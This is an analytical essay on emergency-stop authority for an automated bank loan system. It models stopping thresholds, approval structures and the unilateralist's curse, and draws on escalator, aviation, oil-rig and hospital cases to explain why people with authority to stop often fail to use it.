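A two-person rule reduces wrong stops but increases missed ones. Suppose each of two clerks would mistakenly stop a healthy system 10% of the time and recognise a real fault 90% of the time. If they judge independently and both must agree, wrong stops fall from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But they would stop a faulty system only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so missed stops rise from 10% to 19%.

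In practice, two clerks at the same desk would look at the same files and tend to make the same mistakes. The rule would then prevent fewer wrong stops than the calculation suggests, and would also cause fewer missed stops. It would still delay the stop. If the first clerk needs five minutes to find a colleague and explain the problem, the system wrongly rejects another 10 people. A clerk working alone at night could not stop the system at all.

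The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches protects people from harmful actions, such as an arrest based on a false match. Halting the loan system usually prevents harmful actions, so the same reasoning does not support requiring two people to approve that halt. The reasoning does support a two-person rule for switching off the card-fraud software, because doing so exposes customers to theft.

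### A pause that lapses

The two-minute signal copied from Toyota's assembly lines gives a supervisor time to object before the system halts. The bank could instead let the clerk halt the system immediately and have it restart after 15 minutes unless a manager confirms the halt. A mistaken halt would then end automatically after delaying about 150 applicants.

Public authorities use similar arrangements. Perez notes that the American environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order under the Clean Air Act, effective for up to 60 days, when going to court is not practicable. According to the Italian Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority's president issued the order against ChatGPT alone as a matter of urgency, and the full board ratified it nine days later. The board then agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met a list of conditions, including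 giving people a way to object to the use of their data.

If a pause lapses when the manager doesn't answer in time, a faulty system starts running again. Suppose the manager takes 30 minutes to answer, but the loan system restarts after 15. It wrongly rejects 30 people before he replies. If it also quickly processes the 150 applications that built up during the pause, it wrongly rejects another 30. The total of 60 is the same as if the clerk had left the system running while waiting for approval.

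An automatic restart might also breach the bank's duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, because a manager's failure to answer the phone does not remove the reason for the halt. The London Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book had a safer rule. Staff could place small explosive charges on the rail to warn of an obstruction. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

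For loan decisions, the bank should follow the railway's rule. If the manager does not confirm the clerk's halt within 15 minutes, the system should stay halted and the request should go to an executive on call. A mistaken halt would then last until somebody answers, so the bank would have to pay people to be available. The opposite default makes more sense for the card-fraud software, because each extra minute of the halt helps thieves. A pause that lapses after five minutes would give staff time to look for a fault without leaving customers exposed all night.

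### Review after the halt

Reviewing every stop afterwards lets managers correct a clerk's judgment without making applicants wait for a manager to approve the stop. If three people spend an hour on each review and the bank has twelve stops a year, the reviews take 36 hours of staff time. A review cannot undo an applicant's losses from a wrong stop, so reviews suit stops whose main harm is delay and are a poor substitute for approval when a single mistake could empty customers' accounts.

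The reviewers should also look at cases in which a clerk considered stopping the system but did not, or asked a manager who refused. If they examine only the stops, they will find the wrong ones but overlook the times when someone should have stopped the system and didn't, and they may tighten the rules on stopping as a result.

### Who may order which halt

The Central Line's alarm does different things in different places because the danger of stopping changes. A bank can grade stop authority in the same way, giving each halt to the most junior person who can judge its likely consequences. For the loan-screening system, the result might look like this:

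| Halt | Scope | Reversibility | Danger of stopping | Who may order it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold decisions not yet sent on one type of loan | New applicants for that loan | Staff release the held decisions | Low, a short delay | Clerk, shift manager or executive |
| Stop all new decisions | Every new applicant | Staff reopen the queue, and nobody loses a place | Low at first, but 600 more people wait each hour | Clerk, shift manager or executive |
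| Stop paying out approved loans | Customers whom the bank has promised money | A late payment may cost a customer a house | Moderate | Shift manager or executive |
| Shut down the shared servers | Loan decisions and card-fraud checks | The bank may never recover stolen money | High | Executive |
| Withdraw the loan system for a month | All applicants, and the staff who must replace it | The bank may need weeks to rebuild its normal service | High, unless enough staff can decide by hand | Executive |

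The number of people a stop affects is not enough to decide how senior its approver should be. Stopping all new decisions affects more people than stopping payments, but a customer who expects to complete a house purchase that afternoon has more to lose than one who applied ten minutes ago. The clerk may not know which customers are about to buy, but the shift manager can ask the payments team.

The bank should build these limits into the controls so that the clerk's button cannot affect the shared servers. It also needs a rule for when executives are unavailable, or the most serious halts will have the longest approval delays. If no executive answers within ten minutes, the shift manager and an engineer who knows what else runs on the servers could order the shutdown together.

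Grading also lets the clerk act without waiting for an executive. If she suspects that an attacker has taken over the servers, only an executive may shut them down, but she can stop the loan decisions immediately. This ends the wrong rejections while the executive decides whether the suspected attack justifies losing the fraud checks.

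## Calculating when to stop at once and when to ask first

A clerk who may halt the loan decisions on her own still has to judge how sure she must be before doing so, and when to call a manager first. The short calculation below can help. Its rule and numbers are invented for the loan example, not taken from a published standard.

### The stopping threshold

The rule uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that the fault is real;
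- h, the harm that a real fault does per minute;
- d, the approval delay in minutes;
- K, the cost of a halt.

Assume for now that the manager always judges correctly, so he agrees to every needed stop and refuses every needless one. If the clerk stops the system at once, the halt costs K whether or not the fault is real:

cost of stopping at once = K

If she asks first and the fault is real, the harm continues for d minutes and the bank then halts the system anyway, which costs hd + K. If there is no fault, the manager refuses and nothing is lost. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives:

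cost of asking first = p × (hd + K) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(K + hd)

Stopping at once is better when it costs less:

K < p(K + hd)

Dividing both sides by K + hd gives the stopping threshold:

p > K / (K + hd)

Suppose each wrong rejection does 1,000 euros of harm. At 2 a minute, h is 2,000. A halt costs the bank 200 euros a minute in overtime and lost business, and a needless one lasts 50 minutes while engineers confirm that nothing is wrong, so K is 10,000. (A halt for a real fault may last longer, but the bank pays for the extra time whichever option the clerk chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

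| Approval delay | Harm while waiting, if the fault is real | Threshold for stopping at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4,000 euros | 0.71 |
| 30 minutes | 60,000 euros | 0.14 |
| 45 minutes | 90,000 euros | 0.10 |

If the manager will take 45 minutes to answer, the clerk should stop the system once she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a real fault. If he can answer in two minutes, she should ask him unless she thinks the chance is at least 71%. Below either threshold she should still ask, because the rule compares stopping with asking and does not cover ignoring the problem.

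Judges and doctors use rules of the same form. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) had to decide whether to order a maker of surgical staplers to keep its distributor until a trial settled their dispute. He wrote that a court should grant such an order only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the party asking for the order will win at trial, Hp is the harm to that party if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the other side if the court grants it. Replacing Hp with hd and Hd with K gives the stopping threshold.

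*The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating are equally good. That point varies widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

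### From a probability to a count

The clerk has to estimate the chance of a fault from the files she sees. Suppose, as before, that a healthy system rejects 3 applicants in 10 and a faulty one 5 in 10, and that she looks at the last 20 decisions. Ten rejections are about 5.7 times as likely from a faulty system as from a healthy one. But if only 1 check in 100 coincides with a fault, the odds start at 99 to 1 against a fault. Ten rejections shorten them to about 17 to 1, so the chance of a fault is still about 5%.

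The number of rejections that would justify stopping at once therefore depends on how common faults are as well as on the delay:

| How often a check coincides with a fault | Rejections needed, 45-minute delay | Rejections needed, 2-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

### When the manager is wrong

Managers sometimes refuse a stop that the system needs, as Claymore's manager did for some forty minutes while Piper Alpha burned. Let r be the chance of such a refusal, and L the extra minutes before somebody halts the system anyway. If the fault is real, asking first now costs a further r × h × L on average, and the threshold becomes:

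p > K / (K + h(d + rL))

A risk of refusal therefore has the same effect as a longer delay. If the manager refuses 1 needed stop in 5 and the fault then runs for another two hours, rL adds 24 minutes. This removes much of the benefit of a quick answer. The threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.16 for the manager who answers in two minutes, and from 0.10 to 0.07 for the one who takes 45 minutes.

The manager may also approve needless stops. If he approves half of them, asking him saves only half of K on average, so K/2 replaces K in the formula. Combined with his refusals, this lowers the threshold to 0.09 for a manager who takes two minutes to answer.

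### Stopping first and asking afterwards

The clerk could also stop the system and then ask, with the manager free to release it as soon as he has looked. A needless halt then lasts only as long as he takes to answer, so it costs 200 × d euros, while waiting for him with a real fault costs 2,000 × d. The delay cancels out:

p > 200d / (200d + 2,000d) = 200 / 2,200 = 0.09

Even with a manager who answers in two minutes, she should now stop first if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 9%, compared with 71% when each needless halt lasts 50 minutes. The lower threshold applies only if the manager can safely release the system without a long engineering check and a halt costs less per minute than the fault. If shutting down the shared servers let thieves take 20,000 euros a minute, the threshold would be 91%, which is one reason to reserve that halt for an executive.

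### Decisions in series and in parallel

A bank usually has several people who could notice a fault, and it can let any one of them stop the system or require some of them to agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, people decide in parallel and one person's approval is enough, while in a hierarchy they decide in series and everyone must approve. If the "project" is a stop, accepting a bad project is a wrong stop and rejecting a good one is a missed stop.

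Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compare two ways for two people to make a decision. If each independently approves with probability q, a polyarchy, where either person's approval is enough, approves with probability q(2 − q). A hierarchy, where both must approve, does so with probability q². If any one of n people can approve, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

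Suppose five people each catch a real fault 40% of the time and stop a healthy system 2% of the time, independently. If any one of them may stop the system, the group catches 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of real faults and stops a healthy system 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10% of the time. If two named people must agree, they catch only 0.4² = 16% of real faults and stop a healthy system 0.02² = 0.04% of the time.

The table below adds the average cost of each check, assuming a missed fault costs 90,000 euros (from another 45 minutes of harm) and a wrong stop costs 10,000 euros.

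| Who may stop the system | Real faults caught | Wrong stops | Cost if 1 check in 10 finds a fault present | Cost if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 40% | 2% | 5,580 euros | 738 euros |
| Any one of five | 92% | 10% | 1,565 euros | 1,021 euros |
| Any two of five | 66% | 0.4% | 3,067 euros | 341 euros |
| Two named people, who must both agree | 16% | 0.04% | 7,564 euros | 760 euros |

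Letting anyone stop the system leads to by far the smallest losses when faults are common. When faults are rare, most checks are of a healthy system, and mistaken stops give this rule the largest losses of the four. The best choice is then to let any two of five people stop the system together. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that intermediate structures like this one can achieve better trade-offs than either pure form but require consulting more people.

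The table leaves out the time that consultation takes, and Sah and Stiglitz say their basic model ignores it too. If finding the second person takes five minutes, each fault caught costs another 10,000 euros. The average for any two of five then rises from 341 to about 408 euros, which is still the lowest in its column.

Sah and Stiglitz test whether a second opinion is worth having by asking what to do if the two reviewers disagree. If the answer is to go ahead anyway, the second review is pointless. When 1 check in 100 coincides with a fault and two of these clerks disagree, the probability that the fault is real is 0.11. That is just above the 0.10 threshold, so the bank should stop the system on one clerk's word. If a missed fault cost only 4,000 euros, the threshold would be 0.71, and the second opinion would be worth having.

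The order of the decisions also matters, because the upper levels of a hierarchy review only what the lower levels send up. A manager who hears only the clerk's requests can't catch the 60% of faults she misses, so adding his approval can reduce wrong stops but not missed faults.

Requiring approval can do harm even when a manager trusts his clerk and can always say yes. Sah and Stiglitz make a similar point about hierarchies in general. They argue that a person with the right to intervene also has to gather the information to intervene well, and that a hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy only if that person firmly commits not to intervene. At the bank, that commitment would amount to giving the clerk stop authority.

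### The unilateralist's curse

Wrong stops become more common when anyone may halt the system, even if everyone is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

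The name "unilateralist's curse" adapts the "winner's curse" of auctions. Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item at less. In the model Bostrom and his co-authors use, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a person deciding alone wrongly acts 16% of the time, but in a group of five, at least one person does so 58% of the time.

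They treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, as when one permanent member blocks a resolution in the UN Security Council. A stop is a veto on letting the system run, so the most pessimistic person decides. If 20 people each wrongly stop a healthy system 2% of the time, the chance of a wrong stop at each check is 33%, and with 50 people it is 64%. Five people already catch 92% of faults, so the bank gains little by adding the other 45.

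Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, one of which is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. If the fault is real, though, even a two-minute conversation at the loan desk allows 4 wrong rejections.

Clerks can instead adjust their own estimates of the chance of a fault when nobody else has acted. Suppose a fault is present at 1 check in 10, and one clerk concludes that the system should stop. On her judgment alone, the chance of a fault is 69%. If four equally accurate colleagues have examined the same files and decided against a stop, it falls to 24%. That still justifies stopping the system without waiting for approval if approval takes 45 minutes, but not if it takes two minutes. Her colleagues' inaction is evidence only if they have examined the files and are not just waiting for someone else to act.

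The last remedy is to let the group or one person in it decide, through a law, a custom or a vote. In the simulations, even letting the tallest person decide removes most of the loss. A bank could name one clerk per shift to decide, but she would catch only 40% of faults. A majority vote works very well in the simulations but badly at the loan desk. At least three of the five clerks would agree on a real fault only 32% of the time, because each misses more faults than she catches.

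Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its objection. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have kept quiet if he had deferred to a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may just remember the lone actors who turned out to be right. They also accept that if members of a group are already too reluctant to act alone, urging them to conform makes matters worse.

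That reluctance is a serious possibility with emergency stops. The curse is also milder when people can undo the action, which is another reason to grade stop authority. But undoing each other's actions can also cause problems, for instance if one clerk keeps restarting a system that another keeps halting.

### Where the models break

Clerks at the same desk do not judge independently, although the formulas assume they do. If all five always judged alike, the any-one-may-stop rule would catch 40% of faults, the same as one clerk. If they judged alike half the time and independently otherwise, it would catch 66% instead of 92%, and wrong stops under the two-person rule would rise from 0.04% to about 1%.

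*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured such shared errors in 28 language models, using 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement in the underlying errors, open models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median of 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three barely helped. These figures are a warning to a bank that plans to have several copies of one model watch its loan system, though they do not transfer to bank clerks.

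Accounting for the loss from each error reduced the average loss more than allowing for correlated errors did. On Li and Hai's scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of votes based on the loss from each error reduced this to 52.50, and also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77.

The estimates of harm and cost are harder to defend than the algebra. Posner admitted that a judge usually cannot quantify the factors in his formula, but the stopping rule requires only the ratio of the harm from waiting to the cost of a needless halt. For the bank, a 45-minute delay during a real fault does as much harm as nine needless halts, so it can ask whether it would accept nine needless halts to avoid one such delay. If waiting could kill someone and halting could not, almost any number of needless halts would be acceptable. If both could kill, as in a chemical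 plant, the ratio gives little help and staff need a written shutdown procedure.

Harm that the bank can repair should count for less. In Posner's case, the distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and might never pay damages. If the bank could reduce the lasting harm from each wrong rejection to 100 euros by reopening files and compensating applicants, the threshold for a 45-minute delay would rise from 0.10 to 0.53.

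The bank pays for the halt, but the applicants suffer most of the harm from waiting. If the bank counts only its own lost profit, at 50 euros per wrong rejection, its threshold for a 45-minute delay is 0.69. A manager could apply the rule in good faith with those numbers and leave the system running when the full costs would justify stopping it. Posner's formula counts harm to third parties on whichever side it falls, and the bank should do the same.

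Nobody knows p exactly, especially for a new system with no record of faults, but a rough estimate is often good enough. When approval takes 45 minutes, the clerk only has to judge whether p is above roughly 1 in 10. When it takes two minutes, the threshold is high and harder to judge, but asking unnecessarily costs at most 4,000 euros. If harm builds up at about $10 million a minute, as it did at Knight Capital, avoiding even a one-minute wait would justify a $100,000 halt at a 1% chance of a fault.

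The exact thresholds depend heavily on the estimates of h and K. If each could be half or double the figure used here, the threshold lies between 0.03 and 0.31 for a 45-minute delay, and between 0.38 and 0.91 for a two-minute one. These ranges do not overlap, so the clerk should act on weaker evidence when approval is slow, even if the bank's estimates of the harms are off by that much.

The bank can turn this into an instruction that clerks can follow without doing arithmetic. If about 1 check in 100 coincides with a fault, a clerk who sees 15 or more rejections among the last 20 decisions stops the system without asking. At 11 to 14 rejections, she calls a manager and stops the system herself if nobody answers within two minutes. Below 11, she reports what she has seen and keeps watching.

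## Why people with authority to stop often do not use it

A clerk may let a loan system keep running despite having a stop button, permission to press it and a set number of rejections that should prompt a stop. Escalator riders, airline pilots, oil workers and nurses have all been able to stop something dangerous, or to call someone who could, and often have not done so. Their reasons differ, so a remedy that works for one group may do little for another.

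### Two accidents on one escalator

Nobody at Davis station needed permission to stop the escalator that caught Steven McCluskey's clothing in February 2026. More than a dozen people passed him in 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado en* (2026), which draws on reports by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the stop button or immediately called the emergency services. The inspector on duty was working through the station's opening tasks. McCluskey had no pulse by the time an employee stopped the escalator.

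On 31 July, after the transit authority's campaign about the stop buttons, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and she fell, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the woman injured her hand and that the person ahead of her pressed the stop button. Perez estimates that about two minutes passed before the escalator stopped.

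The campaign may not explain the different responses to the two accidents, because witnesses saw different things. In July, somebody was just ahead of the woman when she fell. In February, riders on a parallel staircase came upon a man lying at the bottom of an escalator before five in the morning, and some may have thought he was drunk or asleep. Passers-by also acted in neighbouring Cambridge that June, pressing the emergency stop when an escalator trapped somebody by loose clothing, according to City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). They may have seen the campaign, read about McCluskey's death, or already known what the button was for.

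Chance could also produce this pattern. If riders promptly pressed the button in half of such accidents, with or without a campaign, one failure followed by one success would occur a quarter of the time. Accidents in which someone presses the button at once seldom make the news, so we can't tell from press reports how often riders failed to act before the campaign.

### Pilots who land when they should climb away

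Airlines require pilots to abandon a dangerous landing and go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Pilots must do this when an approach is "unstable", meaning that, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not yet set up to land. That height is usually 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather.

Flight crews rarely use their authority to abandon an unstable landing approach. Perez describes this stop, the go-around, as "available, mandated, and unused". About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would go around from about 120 of them and continue the other 3,880.

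The 3% figure comes from several earlier studies. Blajev and Curtis (2017) concede in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that these studies are somewhat subjective. Organisations that track compliance told the project off the record that their rates were between 3% and 5%. But a couple of airlines reported rates close to 100%, which suggests that the low figure is not inevitable.

To find out why crews continue, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots, with a median of 10,000 flying hours. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing, and asked them to rate statements about it on a six-point scale:

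| Statement | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I could anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| I was confident that I could fly a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| I expected my company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Afterwards, I thought we should have decided differently | 1.43 | 4.15 |

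The pilots who landed were just as confident as those who went around that they could fly a go-around, and almost as sure that the company would support one. The two groups differed greatly in how dangerous the approach seemed at the time. In the whole survey, 56% of pilots recalling a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to start one, compared with 13% of those recalling a landing.

Many pilots also thought the rules were unrealistic. In a second experiment with hypothetical landings, they thought an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, and that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. A pilot who considers a limit too strict is likely to treat crossing it as a technicality.

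These answers are imperfect evidence because the pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier on average, and a safe landing may have made the approach seem less dangerous in memory. Some of the approaches that ended in a landing probably were less dangerous. Among the randomly assigned pilots, those recalling a go-around were more likely than those recalling a landing to mention wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction (20% against 13%), and not being able to see enough (19% against 10%). Go-arounds also carry risks, and pilots reported that about 1 in 10 had a potentially hazardous outcome. The 3% figure measures how often crews follow the policy, and some of the other 97% may have made a reasonable choice.

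### Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon tested whether the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well was keeping oil and gas out. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill describes the test in *Deep Water* (2011). Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after the crew released it, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", repeated the test on another pipe, saw no flow there and decided that the well was sealed. They then resumed pumping in seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud that was holding the oil and gas down. The rig exploded less than two hours later, killing 11 people.

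Company policies allowed anyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to stop a job they thought was unsafe. In 2011, an investigation panel from the US offshore regulator concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings had contributed to the 2010 blowout.

The commission found that neither BP, which operated the well, nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a procedure for running or interpreting this test, and that the industry had no standard one. This helps explain the failure, because a worker who wanted to stop would have had to dispute an interpretation that experienced colleagues accepted, with no written limit to point to. Since 2013, federal rules have required offshore companies to give everyone on site the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The rules protect a worker who objects, but he still needs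 a way to know which pressure reading is dangerous.

Investigators studied this rig because it exploded. Their findings do not reveal how often crews elsewhere used the same authority and prevented an accident.

### Nurses and the emergency team

Hospitals provide better evidence, because researchers have tested the effect of letting ward staff call for emergency help directly. In the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Lancet, 2005), Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or carry on as before. In the 12 hospitals with a team, staff could call it when a patient met written criteria, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90, or when they were seriously worried. The hospitals trained staff for four months, and the researchers then recorded results for six months.

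| Per 1,000 admissions | 11 hospitals without the new team | 12 hospitals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls to the emergency team nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain the small difference in outcomes. Although hospital staff had permission, written criteria and training, they called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

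It is unclear from the trial whether the teams were ineffective or staff called them too seldom. In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, Chen and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the trial's data and found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where staff made a larger share of their calls early. That comparison was not randomised, and good management might explain both the earlier calls and the fewer deaths. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) combined 29 studies in *Rapid response systems* and found that hospitals with such teams had 13% lower adult mortality and 35% fewer adult cardiac arrests. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after a change, so other improvements made over the same period may have contributed.

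Hospital staff often fail to call for help even when they have noticed the danger. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer et al., 2012) found that 42% of unstable patients in an Australian health service did not receive the required response. Staff had recognised that most of these patients met the criteria, and in interviews they gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not calling. A clerk may be even more reluctant to stop the loan system, because a needless stop delays hundreds of people, whereas a nurse's needless call only brings a team to a bedside.

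### Failing to notice

People can't decide to stop a system because of a fault they haven't seen, and faults are harder to notice when the system is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people a mostly reliable automated aid for a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to flag an event, they were more likely to miss it than people who had worked without an aid. They also sometimes followed the aid when their other instruments contradicted it.

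This automation bias also affects experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A clerk who sees "reject" before she opens an applicant's file will probably find reasons to agree, so the bank could hide the system's decision on a sample of files until she has made her own.

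Attention also fades with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Rare faults are even easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. A clerk who has watched a healthy loan system for months is likewise looking for something rare.

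### Waiting for somebody else

People who notice something odd often look to others to learn whether it matters. The drilling crew had a colleague's explanation for the pressure, and the riders at Davis station could see other riders walking past.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. But a victim needs only one person to act. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of helping and decided independently, at least one would help 84% of the time, almost as often as a lone listener.

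The riders' behaviour at Davis station may therefore be unusual. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is hard to mistake for something harmless, and people influence each other more when the signs are ambiguous. A slightly high number of rejections is ambiguous, much more like the man on the escalator than a fight. Naming one clerk per shift to watch the count would make it clear whose job it is, and the other clerks could still stop the system.

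### Pressure and blame

A halt makes work for the person who orders it. The loan queue grows by 600 people an hour, and a clerk whose bonus depends on finished files loses money during the halt. Pilots in the go-around survey reported little direct pressure of this kind. Those who had landed rated company pressure at 1.25 on a scale of 1 to 4. They rated pressure from other pilots at 1.81, compared with 1.55 among those who had gone around. These small differences suggest that habits among colleagues may matter more than orders from management, although pilots may not recognise every influence on them.

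Blame falls unevenly on the two errors. The bank's log records who made a wrong stop and how many customers it delayed, but several clerks may share responsibility for a missed one, and nobody may ever trace it to them. The stopping threshold shows how much this can distort a decision. Let B be the personal cost to the clerk of blame for a wrong stop, in the same units as the other harms. It adds to the cost of a needless halt, K, so she stops the system without asking only if:

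p > (K + B) / (K + B + hd)

As before, K is 10,000 euros, and a 45-minute approval delay during a real fault does 90,000 euros of harm (hd). Without blame, the threshold is 0.10. Suppose she would let the system wrongly reject 50 more people to avoid a reprimand, which makes B 50,000 euros. Her threshold rises to 60,000 / 150,000 = 0.40. She would then wait for approval in many cases where the applicants need an immediate stop.

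### Protecting people who stop in good faith

*Non-Retaliation for Break-Glass*, an undated page of compliance guidance, advises organisations to promise protection to anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. It also advises that internal auditors check every year whether managers have kept this promise, partly through confidential interviews with people who have used the stop. The EU AI Act does not require either measure. If clerks believed the promise, B in the formula would fall to zero.

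The auditors should also interview clerks who have never stopped the system, because a list of those who have would leave out anyone who was too frightened of her manager to do so.

Protecting people from punishment for stopping probably won't produce many stops on its own. In the go-around survey, only 4% of pilots recalling an unstable landing and 7% of those recalling a go-around said their company reprimanded crews for going around, yet pilots rarely did so. Punishing people for continuing also seems to have little effect. About 45% of the pilots recalling a landing and 50% of those recalling a go-around said their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, a difference too small to rule out chance. If people continue because they think the danger is manageable, changing the penalties does not correct their judgment.

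### A written trigger for the loan system

A written trigger deals with uncertainty by settling in advance which evidence is enough. The clerk's existing instruction tells her to stop without asking at 15 or more rejections in 20 decisions, but a faulty system rejects 10 of 20 on average and reaches 15 in only 2% of checks. The other 98% of the time, she would call a manager or just report what she had seen. If the bank put a counter on her screen, it could use a longer run of decisions and a clearer rule:

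*Every ten minutes, look at the counter for the last 100 decisions. If it shows 45 or more rejections, press the stop button and then phone the shift manager. You do not need to know the cause. You may also stop the system at a lower count if the files give you good reason.*

At a cut-off of 40, each check has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a healthy system. With 48 checks in an eight-hour shift, that is about one wrong stop per shift. A cut-off of 45 reduces this to about one in 20 shifts and still catches the usual fault in 86% of checks. If the first check misses the fault, the next will probably catch it, but the system will have made another 20 wrong rejections by then.

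The trigger works much less well for other faults:

| Fault | Average rejections per 100 | What the trigger does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 20 in 100 applicants | 50 | Catches it in 86% of checks |
| Wrongly rejects 6 in 100 applicants | 36 | Catches it in 4% of checks, after about four hours and 150 wrong rejections on average |
| Wrongly rejects 6 in 100 of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants | 30.6 | Hardly ever catches it |
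| Rejects good applicants and approves an equal number of bad ones | 30 | Catches it only by accident |

The last sentence of the rule covers the faults in the lower rows. MERIT's criteria similarly let staff call the team if they were worried about a patient whose measurements were normal. Without such a sentence, a clerk may read 45 as the minimum for any stop and ignore what she sees in the files. The analyst who studies totals would need a separate trigger for differences between groups.

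Aviation has a similar gap. Just over half of the landing excursions that Blajev and Curtis describe, in which aircraft ran off the runway, followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing. A crew that checked its approach only once, at 1,000 feet, would have found nothing wrong. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend further checks on the way down, and calls that one pilot must always make aloud. If a pilot speaks up only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that he has not noticed a problem, or that he is afraid to contradict the captain.

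They would also let crews adjust some limits before a landing, within guidelines set by the airline. On a long, dry runway, for example, a crew might agree to allow ten seconds to touch down instead of seven. The bank could likewise raise the cut-off for a day when it expects weaker applicants than usual, perhaps after an advertising campaign. It should set the new cut-off before the shift starts, because a clerk who can change the number once the counter reaches 45 can explain away a real fault.

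### Practice and feedback

Practising the button press teaches the clerk where the control is, but she also needs to practise deciding when to use it. The pilots who landed already felt sure they could fly a go-around, so more rehearsal of the manoeuvre might have changed little. A better exercise would give clerks realistic batches of files, some from a faulty system, and have them decide aloud whether to stop. A colleague could play a manager who offers a plausible excuse, like the drilling crew's excuse for the pressure in the pipe.

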